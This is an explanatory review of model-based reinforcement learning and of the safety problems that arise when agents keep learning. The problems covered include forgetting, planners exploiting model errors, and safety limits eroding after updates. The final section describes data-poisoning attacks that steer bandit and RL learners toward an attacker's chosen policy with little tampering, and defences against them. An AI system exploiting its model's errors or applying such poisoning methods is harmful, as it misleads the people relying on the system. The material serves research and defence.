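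All of this took place in simulation, and PlaNet alternated between collecting data and training. *Robo-PlaNet* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Alain and colleagues, 2019) did both at once and performed better in the same number of hours, including on a real robot.

The Dreamer systems kept PlaNet's kind of model but stopped planning at each decision. Like Dyna, they use the model to generate experience and train a policy on it. An actor network chooses actions in imagined sequences of latent states, and a critic network estimates the reward that will follow each sequence. DreamerV2 extended the method to Atari games by using latent states made of discrete categories, as *MuDreamer* (2024) describes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first program to find diamonds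 in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a graded series of easier tasks. During play, the actor picks each action without looking ahead, so corrections to the model take time to affect its behaviour, as in Dyna.

Hafner and colleagues write that DreamerV3 finds diamonds reliably, while *TransDreamerV3* (2025) says it does so only occasionally. Both may be right, because Hafner and colleagues measured the share of trained agents that discover a diamond, and an agent can count as a success even if most of its attempts fail.

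### Predicting only what the planner needs

A model that has to reconstruct images uses much of its capacity on details that don't affect the decision. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which doesn't have to reconstruct them. MuZero turns the board or screen into a hidden state. For each imagined move, it computes a new hidden state and three predictions: the immediate reward, the probable final result, and which move to consider next. It uses these predictions to search a tree of possible moves, examining 800 imagined positions per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions match the rewards it received, the later results, and the moves the search favored.

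MuZero matched AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero had to learn a substitute for them. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier method. It trained on 20 billion frames of each game, equivalent to more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A version designed to reuse old games reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

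Looking ahead helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, it played as well as a planner with a perfect model, even when searching for ten seconds per move after training on searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, performance levelled off at around 100 imagined steps, and MuZero already played well using its trained policy alone. Much of the model's benefit in Atari came from training that policy.

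TD-MPC2 applies a similar idea to robots, whose motors can take any value in a range. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, train a model to predict the next latent state, the reward and the long-term value, with no decoder. The planner looks H steps ahead and scores each sequence as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γᴴQ

Here the r terms are the predicted rewards over the H steps, γ makes later rewards count for less, and Q is the predicted value of everything after the last step. The Q term lets the agent take distant consequences into account without simulating them. With the same settings for every task, TD-MPC2 outperformed SAC, DreamerV3 and its own predecessor across 104 simulated tasks in four groups.

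Hansen and colleagues also trained single models to perform 80 tasks each, using 545 million recorded transitions. The score rose from 16.0 with one million parameters to 68.0 with 48 million and 70.6 with 317 million. They took this as a sign that even larger models would do better. The last increase supports this only weakly, since more than six times as many parameters added 2.6 points.

### Learning on physical robots

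In almost all of these experiments, the agent could fall over any number of times without consequence. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) ran Dreamer on four physical robots with no simulator and no earlier training. One process chose the robot's actions while another continuously trained the networks on the growing replay buffer, so the agent's behaviour changed as it worked.

Their main experiment used a four-legged robot with twelve motors, which started on its back. The reward came in stages, first for being upright, then for a standing posture, and finally for moving forward. The robot rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. SAC, given a similar amount of time, learned to roll over but not to stand. The researchers filtered out abrupt motor commands and moved the robot back whenever it reached the edge of the training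 area.

The researchers then began knocking the walking robot over with a large pole. Within ten minutes of further learning, it could withstand light pushes and quickly get back on its feet after hard ones. The learning curve comes from a single run, and without a comparison robot whose learning had been switched off, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was a response to the pushes rather than ordinary practice.

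Two robot arms learned to move objects between bins, using camera images. They took 8 to 10 hours to approach the speed of a person operating the arm. (*World Models* (2026), a survey, gives ten minutes for this task, which doesn't match the original paper.) One arm stood near large windows and had trained only after dark. At sunrise, strong light fell across the scene and its performance collapsed. The arm kept learning and regained its earlier level in about five hours, which was faster than training from scratch. Updating in operation can restore an agent's performance, but the agent may work badly for hours before the updates help.

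A small wheeled robot using a planning model learned to reach a fixed point in two hours, but a model-free method did about as well, so the planning model was no great advantage on this task. Wu and colleagues add that many hours of learning wear out the hardware, which may then need repair.

### Preparing a network to adapt quickly

Five hours is too long a delay for most changes an agent meets in operation. Engineers can shorten it by training the network in advance on many conditions, so that a few new observations are enough to adjust it. One way to do this is meta-learning, which trains the network to perform well after an update rather than before one.

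Suppose an engineer has recorded transitions on several surfaces. For each surface i, the training program takes the current parameters w, makes a trial update from a few transitions, and measures the updated network's error on other transitions from the same surface. It then looks for the w that makes the total of these errors smallest:

minimise Σᵢ Eᵢ(w − η∇eᵢ(w))

Here eᵢ is the error on the few transitions used for the trial update, ∇eᵢ is its gradient, η is the learning rate, and Eᵢ is the error on the other transitions. Ordinary training would minimise Σᵢ Eᵢ(w), the error without any update. If a robot reaches its full commanded speed on tarmac but only 20% of it on ice, and can't sense which surface it is on, an ordinarily trained network might predict 60%, which is wrong for both. A meta-trained network might also start at 60%, but one update should move its prediction most of the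 way to the correct value for either surface.

Test-time training updates a network on the data it receives during use, usually from its own prediction errors, because nobody is supplying correct answers. The AdaJEPA agent works this way, and its gains on simulated pushing tasks are among the strongest results of 2026 for updating a neural planning model in operation.

Adaptation is also faster when the agent has less to change. Ward and colleagues' ground robot had only eight coefficients to adjust, and it adapted to simulated ice in seconds. The robot arm had to retrain whole networks that had not been trained on daylight, although the sunrise was also a different and probably harder problem. Hansen and colleagues tested a slower kind of preparation in simulation, training TD-MPC2 on 70 tasks and then for 20,000 steps on each of ten new ones. It scored about twice as high on the new tasks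 as an agent that started from scratch.

All of these methods depend on what the engineers included in advance. A network trained to adapt to different surfaces may adapt to a broken leg no faster than any other network.

### Training first or updating in operation

Researchers often describe systems such as PlaNet and TD-MPC2 as learning online, because the agents collect their own data while they train. This differs from continuing to learn after release. A fall in a simulator does no damage, and researchers can discard a run that goes wrong. If engineers then release the trained network without further updates, it is a frozen model, even though it learned online during training.

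| System | How it chooses actions | When the network changed in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| PETS | Plans with the model | Between simulated trials |
| PlaNet | Plans with the model | Between simulated episodes |
| MuZero | Searches with the model | During training on games |
| DreamerV3 | Uses a policy trained on imagined experience | During training on games and simulations |
| TD-MPC2, 80-task version | Plans with the model | During training on recorded data |
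| DayDreamer | Uses a policy trained on imagined experience | While physical robots were working |

DayDreamer is the only system in the table whose main results come from updating a network on working machines. The others show that a network can be a good enough model for planning or for training a policy, and an agent that learns in operation also needs such a model. They don't show that the model would stay good enough through months of unsupervised updates.

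Recent surveys still treat these systems as current. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* places TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, and lists robustness and reliability in deployment as open problems. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents DayDreamer alongside V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video, and Cosmos, a large general-purpose model. Much of the newer work gets its breadth from large data sets collected before the robot starts work. *World Models* reports growing interest in hybrids of explicit planning and such pretrained models. A large pretrained network may need fewer updates in operation because its training data covers more situations, but each update changes a model that is used for many more tasks.

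### What engineers give up by using a network

A neural network can learn from limited experience because its predictions share parameters. In TD-MPC2, for example, the learned descriptions of tasks with similar physics ended up close together, so practice at one could help with another. But shared parameters can also spread mistaken corrections and let new learning erase old skills.

It is also hard to find out what an update has changed. Engineers can compare the old and new networks' predictions on the same test cases, but they can't identify all the differences by reading the parameters. A decoder, which turns a model's predictions back into pictures, gives some help. When Wu and colleagues decoded one robot's predictions, they saw a motionless orange ball become a green one. MuZero and TD-MPC2 have no decoder, and MuZero's hidden states don't have to correspond to anything in the world.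 In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues point out that a model may keep all the information it needs to predict reward but lose information that matters for safety. For example, if a delivery robot's reward depended only on travel time, its model might represent an empty corridor and one with a child standing near the wall as the same state.

Neural networks also lack the reliable warning that a Gaussian process gives when it has no relevant data. Chua and colleagues found that a network's predicted range can take arbitrary values for inputs unlike its training data. The range may be very narrow, in which case the planner will treat an unreliable prediction as nearly certain. An ensemble reduces this risk but, as the experiment by Lu and colleagues showed, does not remove it. Hansen and colleagues caution that giving a learned model unconstrained control of a physical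 robot can end in catastrophic failure without additional safety checks.

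## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

Updating can make a planning model worse even when nobody has tampered with the observations. New training can erase what the model learned about earlier tasks, or leave the network less able to learn. The planner may favour actions whose value the model overestimates, and the agent may learn from records that pair an outcome with the wrong action.

### Forgetting earlier tasks

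Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on new data. It happens because the network uses the same parameters for many predictions. Suppose a model predicts how far a handle will move when a robot arm pulls it. It predicts u for a door and u + v for a drawer, where u and v are parameters. The door moves one unit, so the model learns u = 1 and leaves v at 0. The robot then works only on a jammed drawer, which doesn't move. The model predicts 1 for the drawer, and gradient steps lower u and v equally until u = 0.5 and v = −0.5. The drawer prediction is now right, but the door prediction has halved. The values u = 1 and v = −1 would fit both, but the model reaches them only if it still trains on the door.

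Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, measured this effect with a simulated robot arm. They placed six tasks in a circle around the arm, including pressing a button, opening a door and closing a window. The physics stayed the same, but the arm practised one task at a time, so each task gave it data from a different part of the simulated world. The agents in this table all used model-predictive control and differed only in how they updated their models.

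| How the agent updated its model | Success across all six tasks at the end | Failure on the current task, averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a network on the current task only | 25% | 38% |
| Penalised changes to parameters that had mattered earlier | 40% | 34% |
| Replayed a limited sample of old transitions | 62% | 31% |
| Replayed every old transition | 73% | 31% |
| Fitted a linear layer to the whole history | 73% | 28% |

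The agent in the first row lost each skill as soon as it moved to the next task. The agent in the last row is Liu and Fu's own design. It turns each state and action into a long list of fixed random features, most of them zero, and learns only the coefficients W that convert these features into a predicted change of state:

W = (A + cI)⁻¹B

Here A is a running sum of the products of the features with each other, B is a running sum of their products with the observed changes, I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant. The order in which transitions arrive doesn't affect the sums, so a door transition counts as much after a million drawer transitions as it did before. At each step the agent recalculates only the coefficients of the few active features, so the amount of computation per update stays constant.

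Liu, Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on the model's regret, which is how much its total prediction error exceeds that of the best fixed coefficients chosen in hindsight. The limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of steps, so it rises by only about 40% between a thousand steps and a million. But the proof assumes that new observations stay close to earlier ones, and increasingly so as the record grows. An agent most needs to learn when new observations differ from earlier ones. The design also suits a world with fixed physics. If the door's hinge rusted, the old records would still count in full, and the model would adapt as slowly as the delivery robot that averaged over all its trips.

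Replaying old transitions is the more common defence, and how well it works depends on which ones the agent keeps. In *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022) trained DreamerV2 on four dungeon-game tasks for a million steps each. Its replay buffer held only the latest million steps, so by the end of each task it contained nothing from the previous one. The agent partly forgot the early tasks.

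They then tried reservoir sampling, which stores the t-th attempt with probability n/t, where n is the number of attempts the buffer can hold. Every attempt so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer. This reliably reduced forgetting, but it doesn't give every task the same space. In another test, the agent spent 0.4 million steps on one task and 2.4 million on the next, with a buffer that held 0.4 million. Only a seventh of an even sample of that history would come from the first task, and the agent forgot that task much as it had with the ordinary buffer. This is a worry for safety because if a robot meets emergencies in one hour out of a thousand, an even sample of its experience will contain very little about them.

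### Losing the ability to learn

Plasticity is a network's capacity to learn something new, and long training can reduce it. This can happen when parts of the network stop responding. Many networks are built from units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes a unit's input below zero for every observation, the gradient for that unit's parameters is also zero, and further gradient steps on the same kind of data can't reactivate it. The network then has fewer working parameters to learn with. Protecting a network against forgetting can also reduce plasticity. Liu, Fu and colleagues point out that some methods look for each new solution only among the parameter values that still fit the old data, and may run out of such values.

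In their experiment, agents without a planning model did worse on the current task when they used methods for retaining old skills. They ran Soft Actor-Critic, the model-free method, on the same six tasks. It failed on the current task 68% of the time when trained on that task alone, and 77% to 79% of the time with any of four retention methods. In the agents with planning models, retention was associated with fewer failures on the current task, as the table shows. Those agents can use a model of how the arm moves on every task, whereas a policy for opening a door is little use for pressing a button.

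Kessler and colleagues also found that earlier learning helped DreamerV2 on three grid puzzles, which it struggled to learn separately but solved when it learned them in sequence. Enlarging the replay buffer prevented forgetting, but the agent then failed to learn the hardest dungeon tasks. When the goal moved within a familiar grid, old records of the reward's location could interfere with learning the new one.

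All this is evidence of slower learning, which is different from the lasting damage that unresponsive units would cause. These experiments, which covered only four or six tasks, give no reason to think that planning models lose plasticity quickly, but they don't show whether such a model would still learn well after years of updates.

### Plans that exploit the model's errors

Planners tend to pick plans that the model overrates, though PETS reduces this tendency by averaging several networks. The tendency can do harm even when the model is almost always right. Suppose a model predicts accurately for all but one in every thousand action sequences, and greatly overrates that one. Its average error could be very low, but a planner that draws 1,000 sequences at random has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated sequence. With 3,000 sequences, the number that Ward and colleagues' ground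 robot tried at a time, the chance is 95%. If an overrated sequence looks better than all the accurately predicted ones, the planner chooses it, and a more thorough search makes this more likely.

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) observe in *Mismatched No More* that a learning agent may seek out the small fraction of states where a mostly accurate model is wrong. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour. They add that an agent with an inaccurate model may act in ways that never expose its errors. This means the model can be inaccurate even when the agent behaves well.

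Online learning corrects some of these errors because the agent tries the overrated plan and observes the result. But it may then choose another overrated plan, and a physical robot can break something each time. Uncertainty estimates help less than one might expect because, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of world-model safety, confidence that is correct on average may still be wrong for the particular plans the planner selects. The same selection can undermine a safety limit, since a planner that must keep predicted damage below a threshold will tend to accept plans whose damage the model underestimates.

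### Better predictions, worse control

Engineers usually train a planning model to predict accurately, then use it to earn reward. Researchers call the difference between these two aims objective mismatch. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview of the field, gives the example of an image-prediction model that is too small to capture everything. Such a model can reduce its error more by predicting the background well than by following a small moving object. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a ball that covers 20 pixels takes up about 0.5% of the picture, so a model that missed the ball completely could still get more than 99% of the pixels right and be useless for catching it.

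Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether models that predict better also help a planner earn more reward. They used the PETS method to train 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah. They then compared each model's likelihood, which measures how much probability it gave to what actually happened, with the reward a planner earned using it. Models with higher likelihood on records of expert behaviour tended to lead to more reward, but there was no clear relationship when likelihood was measured on records covering the whole range of states.

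Reward and prediction accuracy also peaked at different times during training. Lambert and colleagues tested the pole-balancing controller after each pass through the training data. With networks that predicted a range of outcomes, the reward rose and eventually fell, while predictions on held-out data were still slowly improving after 500 passes. An engineer who watched only the prediction error would have kept training after the controller had reached its best performance.

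They then searched for a model that predicted well but controlled badly. They started with one that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The search cut the reward to 98 while slightly raising the likelihood. In the example they plotted, the two models' plans differed at only one moment, when a small change in the parameters strongly affected the result. Because the model was found by a deliberate search, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one like it. It does prove that a model can pass a test of predictive accuracy after losing nearly half its reward.

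One remedy is to weight the model's errors more heavily in states the agent will visit. Lambert and colleagues gave the greatest weight to transitions close to an expert's path. This helped with small data sets but made results more variable on large ones. Training only on transitions very close to the path made the controller worse, because the model then learned too little about recovering from small deviations. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance. Eysenbach and colleagues instead train the model and the policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the agent's expected reward. Their practical version, which follows that objective only loosely, performed about as well as earlier methods and better on certain hard-to-explore tasks.

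The mismatch matters more for an agent that keeps learning. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a model that fits only the situations the agent's current policy visits is often acceptable for a single fixed task, but not once the environment changes. The agent then has to act in situations where nobody has checked whether the model is useful, and a lower average prediction error doesn't show that the latest update helped.

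### Learning from the wrong action

Many robots have a safety system that can replace the agent's action. Suppose a robot proposes to drive on, but the safety system brakes instead and the robot stops just short of a wall. If the record pairs this outcome with the proposed action, the model learns that driving on makes the robot stop safely. Each intervention adds another such record, which makes driving at walls seem safer. The planner will then propose it more readily, which is dangerous if the safety system is slow or switched off.

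Not every part of an agent should learn from the executed action, though. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), a task policy proposes actions for completing the task. A second network estimates the risk that a proposed action will eventually break a rule, such as a ban on toppling blocks, and if the risk is too high, a recovery policy chooses the action instead. The agent stores each outcome twice, with the proposed action in the task policy's data and the executed action in the recovery policy's data. Some versions of the recovery policy plan with a learned model, which therefore trains on the actions the robot actually took.

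The task policy needs to be trained on the actions it proposes so that it learns what they lead to. If it proposes to shove through the blocks and the recovery policy backs away, it should learn that proposing the shove achieves nothing. If the training record includes only the backing away, the task policy learns nothing about the shove and may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested this in a simulated task where a robot had to lift a red block out of a group without toppling any of the others. When they trained the task policy on executed actions instead, the agent rarely completed the task.

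They didn't run the opposite test, in which a planning model trains on proposed actions, so their experiment doesn't show how much damage that would do. The claim that the model would learn a false consequence is inferred from how the records arise. Wang and colleagues say a model can legitimately use the proposed action only if its purpose is to predict the robot and its safety system as a single unit. Such a model would go out of date whenever the safety system changed, as it does in Recovery RL, where the recovery policy keeps learning throughout.

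A false pairing can also arise without a safety system. A motor at its limit delivers less than the controller commanded, and a command that arrives late takes effect later than the log shows. Engineers can avoid most of these errors by logging the commanded action, the executed action and the time of each.

### Why a prediction error doesn't reveal its cause

An agent learns from the gap between what it predicted and what it observed, but the same gap can have several causes. Suppose a robot receives a command to drive at one metre per second for one second and then stop. Its model predicts that it will move one metre in that second, but at the end of it the position sensor reads 0.8 metres.

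| Possible cause | Reading after one second | Reading once the robot has stopped | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wheels slip on a wet floor | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | Update the model |
| The sensor reading is 0.2 seconds old | 0.8 m | 1.0 m | Correct the timing and leave the model alone |
| The motors start and stop 0.2 seconds late | 0.8 m | 1.0 m | Include the delay in the model |
| Somebody is falsifying the readings | 0.8 m | Whatever the attacker chooses | Discard the data |

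At the end of the first second, the robot can't tell whether it slipped, its motors started late, its sensor reading is old, or someone deliberately corrupted the data. If it waits until it has stopped, it can distinguish slipping from the two delays, but it needs a record of when the motors started to tell the delays apart. Deliberate corruption can imitate any of the other three cases.

A wrong diagnosis produces a wrong update. If the sensor reading was old but the robot concludes that its wheels were slipping, it will expect to cover only 0.8 metres per second. It will then plan to drive for 2.5 seconds to reach a shelf 2 metres away, and will overshoot by half a metre unless it corrects itself on the way. The hotel robot described by Liu, Mazumder and colleagues has a similar problem, since it must work out what kind of visitor it has met before it can adapt.

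Prediction errors are still a useful sign that something is wrong, and some safety monitors use them this way. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which such errors revealed changed dynamics in simulation and unexpected forces on a real four-rotor drone. However, detecting a disturbance doesn't identify its source, which an agent needs to know before it updates its model. Researchers often have the same difficulty because, according to the survey, many studies of real systems lack the intermediate records needed to tell a bad model from a badly specified goal or a late action.

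### Whether safe behaviour survives updates

An update to the planning model can change which plans look safe, even if nobody has touched the planner or its safety limits. Researchers have tested this less than they have tested forgetting. The survey by Wang and colleagues, which cites 163 works from a search that ran through September 2026, notes that studies such as those by Kessler and by Liu and Fu measure whether an agent can still do its old tasks. They don't measure whether behaviour that used to be safe remains safe after repeated updates, and the survey found limited evidence on that question. It doesn't claim to cover every paper, so relevant tests may exist elsewhere. (Agents built on language models can also lose safe behaviour through their own self-improvement, which is called misevolution.)

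Testing an agent's old skills doesn't show whether it still behaves safely. In a benchmark from *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), for example, a simulated half-cheetah earns reward for running fast but must stay below about 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps it loses a leg or gets one back. An agent that forgot the speed limit could run faster and earn more, so a test that measured only reward would count the loss of safe behaviour as an improvement.

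Coursey and colleagues therefore set two requirements for every condition k that the agent has already learned:

Vₖ ≥ Vₖ* − ε and Cₖ ≤ dₖ

Vₖ is the reward that the agent's current policy would earn in condition k, Vₖ* is the reward that the best policy for that condition earned, and ε is the loss of reward the engineers will tolerate. Cₖ is the expected safety cost, which for the half-cheetah is the number of steps above the speed limit, and dₖ is the highest safety cost the engineers allow. The safety requirement also applies to the condition the agent is learning now.

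Existing methods generally failed to meet both requirements at once. In an example from *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), an agent whose training penalised changes to parameters important for earlier conditions forgot less than one trained by a standard safety method, but it heavily violated the safety limits. When each violation also reduced its reward, the agent still forgot less than the safety-trained one and kept to the limits about as well. In the wider set of tests by Coursey and colleagues, such remedies only partly resolved the conflict between the two requirements.

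These experiments used policies without planning models, so they don't fill the gap the survey describes. They also made the problem easier than it would be in operation. The limits applied to average cost, so an agent could satisfy them and still commit individual violations. The agents were told whenever conditions changed, whereas a robot that damaged a leg in the field would have to infer the damage from its prediction errors.

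## How much false experience does it take to mislead a learner?

The amount of false experience needed to mislead a learner depends mainly on how much true experience it has kept and whether it still tests actions it has rejected. For simple learners, theorists have worked out how little false experience an attacker needs and how much a better-designed learner can limit the damage.

### The two routes with an attacker

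The delivery robot leaves route A once it estimates the chance of a block at more than 8/30, or about 27%. Suppose the true chance is 10%, and the robot has met 2 blocks in 20 trips. Somebody then makes it record a block on each of the next five trips, although A was clear every time. The robot has now counted 7 blocks in 25 trips, so it expects A to take 18.4 minutes and switches to B, which takes 18.

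If the robot had met 100 blocks in 1,000 trips, the attacker would need 228 false reports. In general, the number of false reports in a row must exceed

N(p* − q) / (1 − p*)

Here N is the number of trips on record, q is the share of them with a block, and p* is the share at which the robot switches, 8/30. When q is 10%, the number of false reports needed is about 23% of N, so an attack takes the fewest reports when the robot is new. For the robot with the ten-trip memory, three false reports are enough however long it has been working, or two if a real block is still among the ten.

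The damage can also outlast the attack. Two clear trips on A would lower the estimate from 7/25 to 7/27, enough to send the robot back to A, but it now drives on B and never makes those trips. Each trip on B takes 5 minutes longer than A's true average, so at one trip a day, five false reports waste about 30 hours in the following year. If the robot occasionally tests A, the attacker must falsify those tests too, but a robot that has settled on B makes few of them.

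### Regret and the corruption budget

The choice between routes is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the reward of the action it picked. Its choice doesn't affect the situation it faces next. Regret measures how much worse the agent did than the best fixed choice in hindsight:

Regret = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ)

Here rₜ(a) is the reward that action a would bring in round t, and aₜ is the action the agent took. If A would have taken 1,300 minutes over 100 trips and the robot spent 1,800 minutes on B, its regret is 500 minutes. Every learner has some regret because it must try actions before it can reject them. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, for example in proportion to √T or log T, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

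Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, added a corruption budget C, which limits the attacker's total tampering:

Σₜ maxₐ |rₜ(a) − r⁰ₜ(a)| ≤ C

Here r⁰ₜ(a) is the reward before tampering, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a 10-minute trip counts as 1 and a 40-minute trip as 0, each false report of a block on a clear trip uses one unit of the attacker's budget. The attack on the robot with 20 trips on record therefore used 5 units, and the regret it caused grows by 5 minutes with every later trip. Lykouris and colleagues point out that standard bandit learners have the same weakness, because they base most of their decisions on a short initial phase. Tampering with about log T early rounds can make these learners permanently discard the best action.

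Innocent disturbances also count toward the budget. The paper gives the example of a restaurant that becomes less pleasant during construction next door. The theory assumes a fixed underlying world and treats any departure from it as corruption, so a learner designed to ignore false reports of roadworks will also be slow to respond to real ones.

### What the attacker can change

Attackers differ in what they can reach, which affects both the difficulty of the attack and the chance of noticing it.

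| What the attacker changes | Example on route A | Is the robot's record accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Alters the logged trip time from 10 minutes to 40 | No |
| Observation | Forges a traffic message that reports a block | No |
| Transition | Puts a barrier across the road as the robot arrives | Yes |
| Nothing directly, but acts in the same environment | Drives a van that often double-parks on A when the robot is due | Yes |

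A check for forged data might catch the first two attacks, but it would miss the barrier and the van, just as it would miss the intruder's staged port scans. In the mathematical models, an attacker who controls transitions can choose the next state directly, within a budget, whereas the van's driver can influence the robot only through actions that any driver could take. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies attackers like the driver, who poison another agent's training through their own behaviour.

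### Why simple learners are cheap to mislead

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018), an attacker sees each action the learner chooses and the reward that follows, and can lower the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker doesn't know the true average reward of each action. It aims to make the learner almost always choose a particular inferior action, called the target.

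The attacker leaves the target action's rewards alone and makes every other action look worse when the learner tries it. As the learner comes to prefer the target, it tries the others less often, so the attacker needs to tamper less often. Jun and colleagues prove that the total tampering needed grows only with log T, where T is the number of rounds, for two standard learners. The first, ε-greedy, sometimes picks an action at random, with a probability that falls over time. The second, UCB (upper confidence bound), favours actions it has tried only a few times. Raising the target's rewards instead would require far more tampering, because the attacker would have to do it on nearly every round.

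In a simulation with two actions, the ε-greedy learner chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without it. Under attack, UCB chose the worse action in all but 2 of ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without it. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduced the total change to rewards needed to mislead UCB from the order of log T to √log T, where T is the number of rounds, and gave the first lower bound on how much an attacker must change them. As T rises from a thousand to a million, log T doubles, while √log T rises by about 41%.

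These results assume that the attacker can change a reward by any amount. If the robot averages its trip times, a single false time of 120 minutes added to 20 real trips would make A look slower than B. If the robot rejected any time above 40 minutes, the attacker would again need five false reports. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that bounded rewards need a separate analysis.

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a more general learner that updates its model after each new data point, and treat the attack as a control problem. The state is the learner's current model and the incoming data point, and the action is the altered point the attacker passes on. The attacker tries to minimise a running total of how far the model is from the attacker's target and how much the attacker changes the data. It can plan with model-predictive control, as many agents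 do.

The attacker doesn't need to know what data will arrive. It can estimate the distribution from what it has seen, and Zhang and colleagues limit how much this ignorance costs it:

extra cost ≤ γ · c · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the error in the estimated distribution, c is the largest possible cost in one step, and γ makes later costs count for less. When the data come from a finite set, ε shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations. The limit is loose for an attacker who plans far ahead. With γ = 0.99, it exceeds the largest possible total cost, and so is uninformative, until ε falls below about 0.01. The attacks nevertheless came close to the best possible in experiments on synthetic and real data. The analysis assumes that each data point arrives independently of the learner's behaviour, which doesn't hold for an agent whose actions determine what it observes.

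Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, study a victim that moves between states and an attacker who wants it to follow a complete policy of the attacker's choosing. The attacker can always achieve this by changing rewards, though the changes sometimes have to be large. Changing transitions instead may not work. For example, if every state and action gives the same reward, changing where the agent ends up has no effect on the reward it receives. In a test with four states, the attack on transitions became impossible when the attacker wanted the target policy to beat every alternative by more than 0.85 in average reward.

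Against an agent that is still learning, the attacker leaves the results of the target policy's actions unchanged and alters only the results of other actions. The average amount of alteration per step then tends to zero for any learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. Such a learner soon stops trying actions that look worse, which is normally a strength, but here it leaves the attacker less to alter. The attacker doesn't need to know the learning algorithm but does need to know the true rewards and transitions, which few real attackers would know exactly. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha and Radanovic, 2020), allows the attacker to manipulate both rewards and transitions.

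*Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021) reports that small, carefully chosen changes to the data used to build an engineering controller can make the controlled system unstable.

### Learners that tolerate some corruption

A learner can protect itself by not basing a decision on any single batch of evidence. Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of a bandit learner, called layers, in parallel. In each round, the program picks one layer at random to choose the action and learn from the result. Fast layers are picked often and reach a decision early, while slow layers are picked rarely and so receive a small part of the corruption. If a layer is picked in one round in 16, an attacker who falsifies 16 reports will corrupt one of that layer's observations on average. When a slow layer rejects an action, the faster layers must reject it too, which stops them from indefinitely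 acting on a false early result.

The learner doesn't need to know C in advance. Its expected regret is at most of the order

Σₐ (K·C + log T) / Δₐ

apart from a logarithmic factor. K is the number of actions, Δₐ is the difference in average reward between the best action and action a, and the sum covers the inferior actions. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) compares this bound with a sharper one from 2019, in which the corruption term K·C is added to the sum of 1/Δₐ instead of multiplied by it. In the route problem, K is 2 and Δ is 5/30, or 1/6. For C = 100, and again leaving out logarithms, the older bound gives about 1,200 and the newer one about 206.

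No learner can remove the dependence on C entirely. An attacker with enough budget can make a world in which A is better look just like one in which A is worse. While the attacker keeps this up, the robot gets the same observations in both worlds, so any rule it follows must do badly in one of them. Lykouris and colleagues prove that a learner whose regret grows only with log T on clean data must have regret of the same order as the corruption on some corrupted problems.

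This is compatible with the small attacks of Jun and colleagues, which targeted standard learners and were also measured differently. Their attacker sees the learner's choice first, and only changes to the reward the learner receives are counted. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the attacker tampers before the learner draws its action, and C includes the largest change to any action in each round, even one the learner didn't take. An attacker who had to keep a false block ready on A every day would add a unit to C even on days when the robot took B. The same attack could therefore total about log T by one measure and close to T by the other, so a guarantee in terms of C means little unless one knows how C is counted.

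*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) considers a stronger attacker, whose tampering can depend on the action the learner has just taken. Rewards depend on d features of the action and may also change from round to round. The lower bound on regret is of the order d√T + dC. The first term in the best earlier algorithm's bound was √d times larger, or ten times larger with 100 features. The paper presents a nearly optimal bound for this case.

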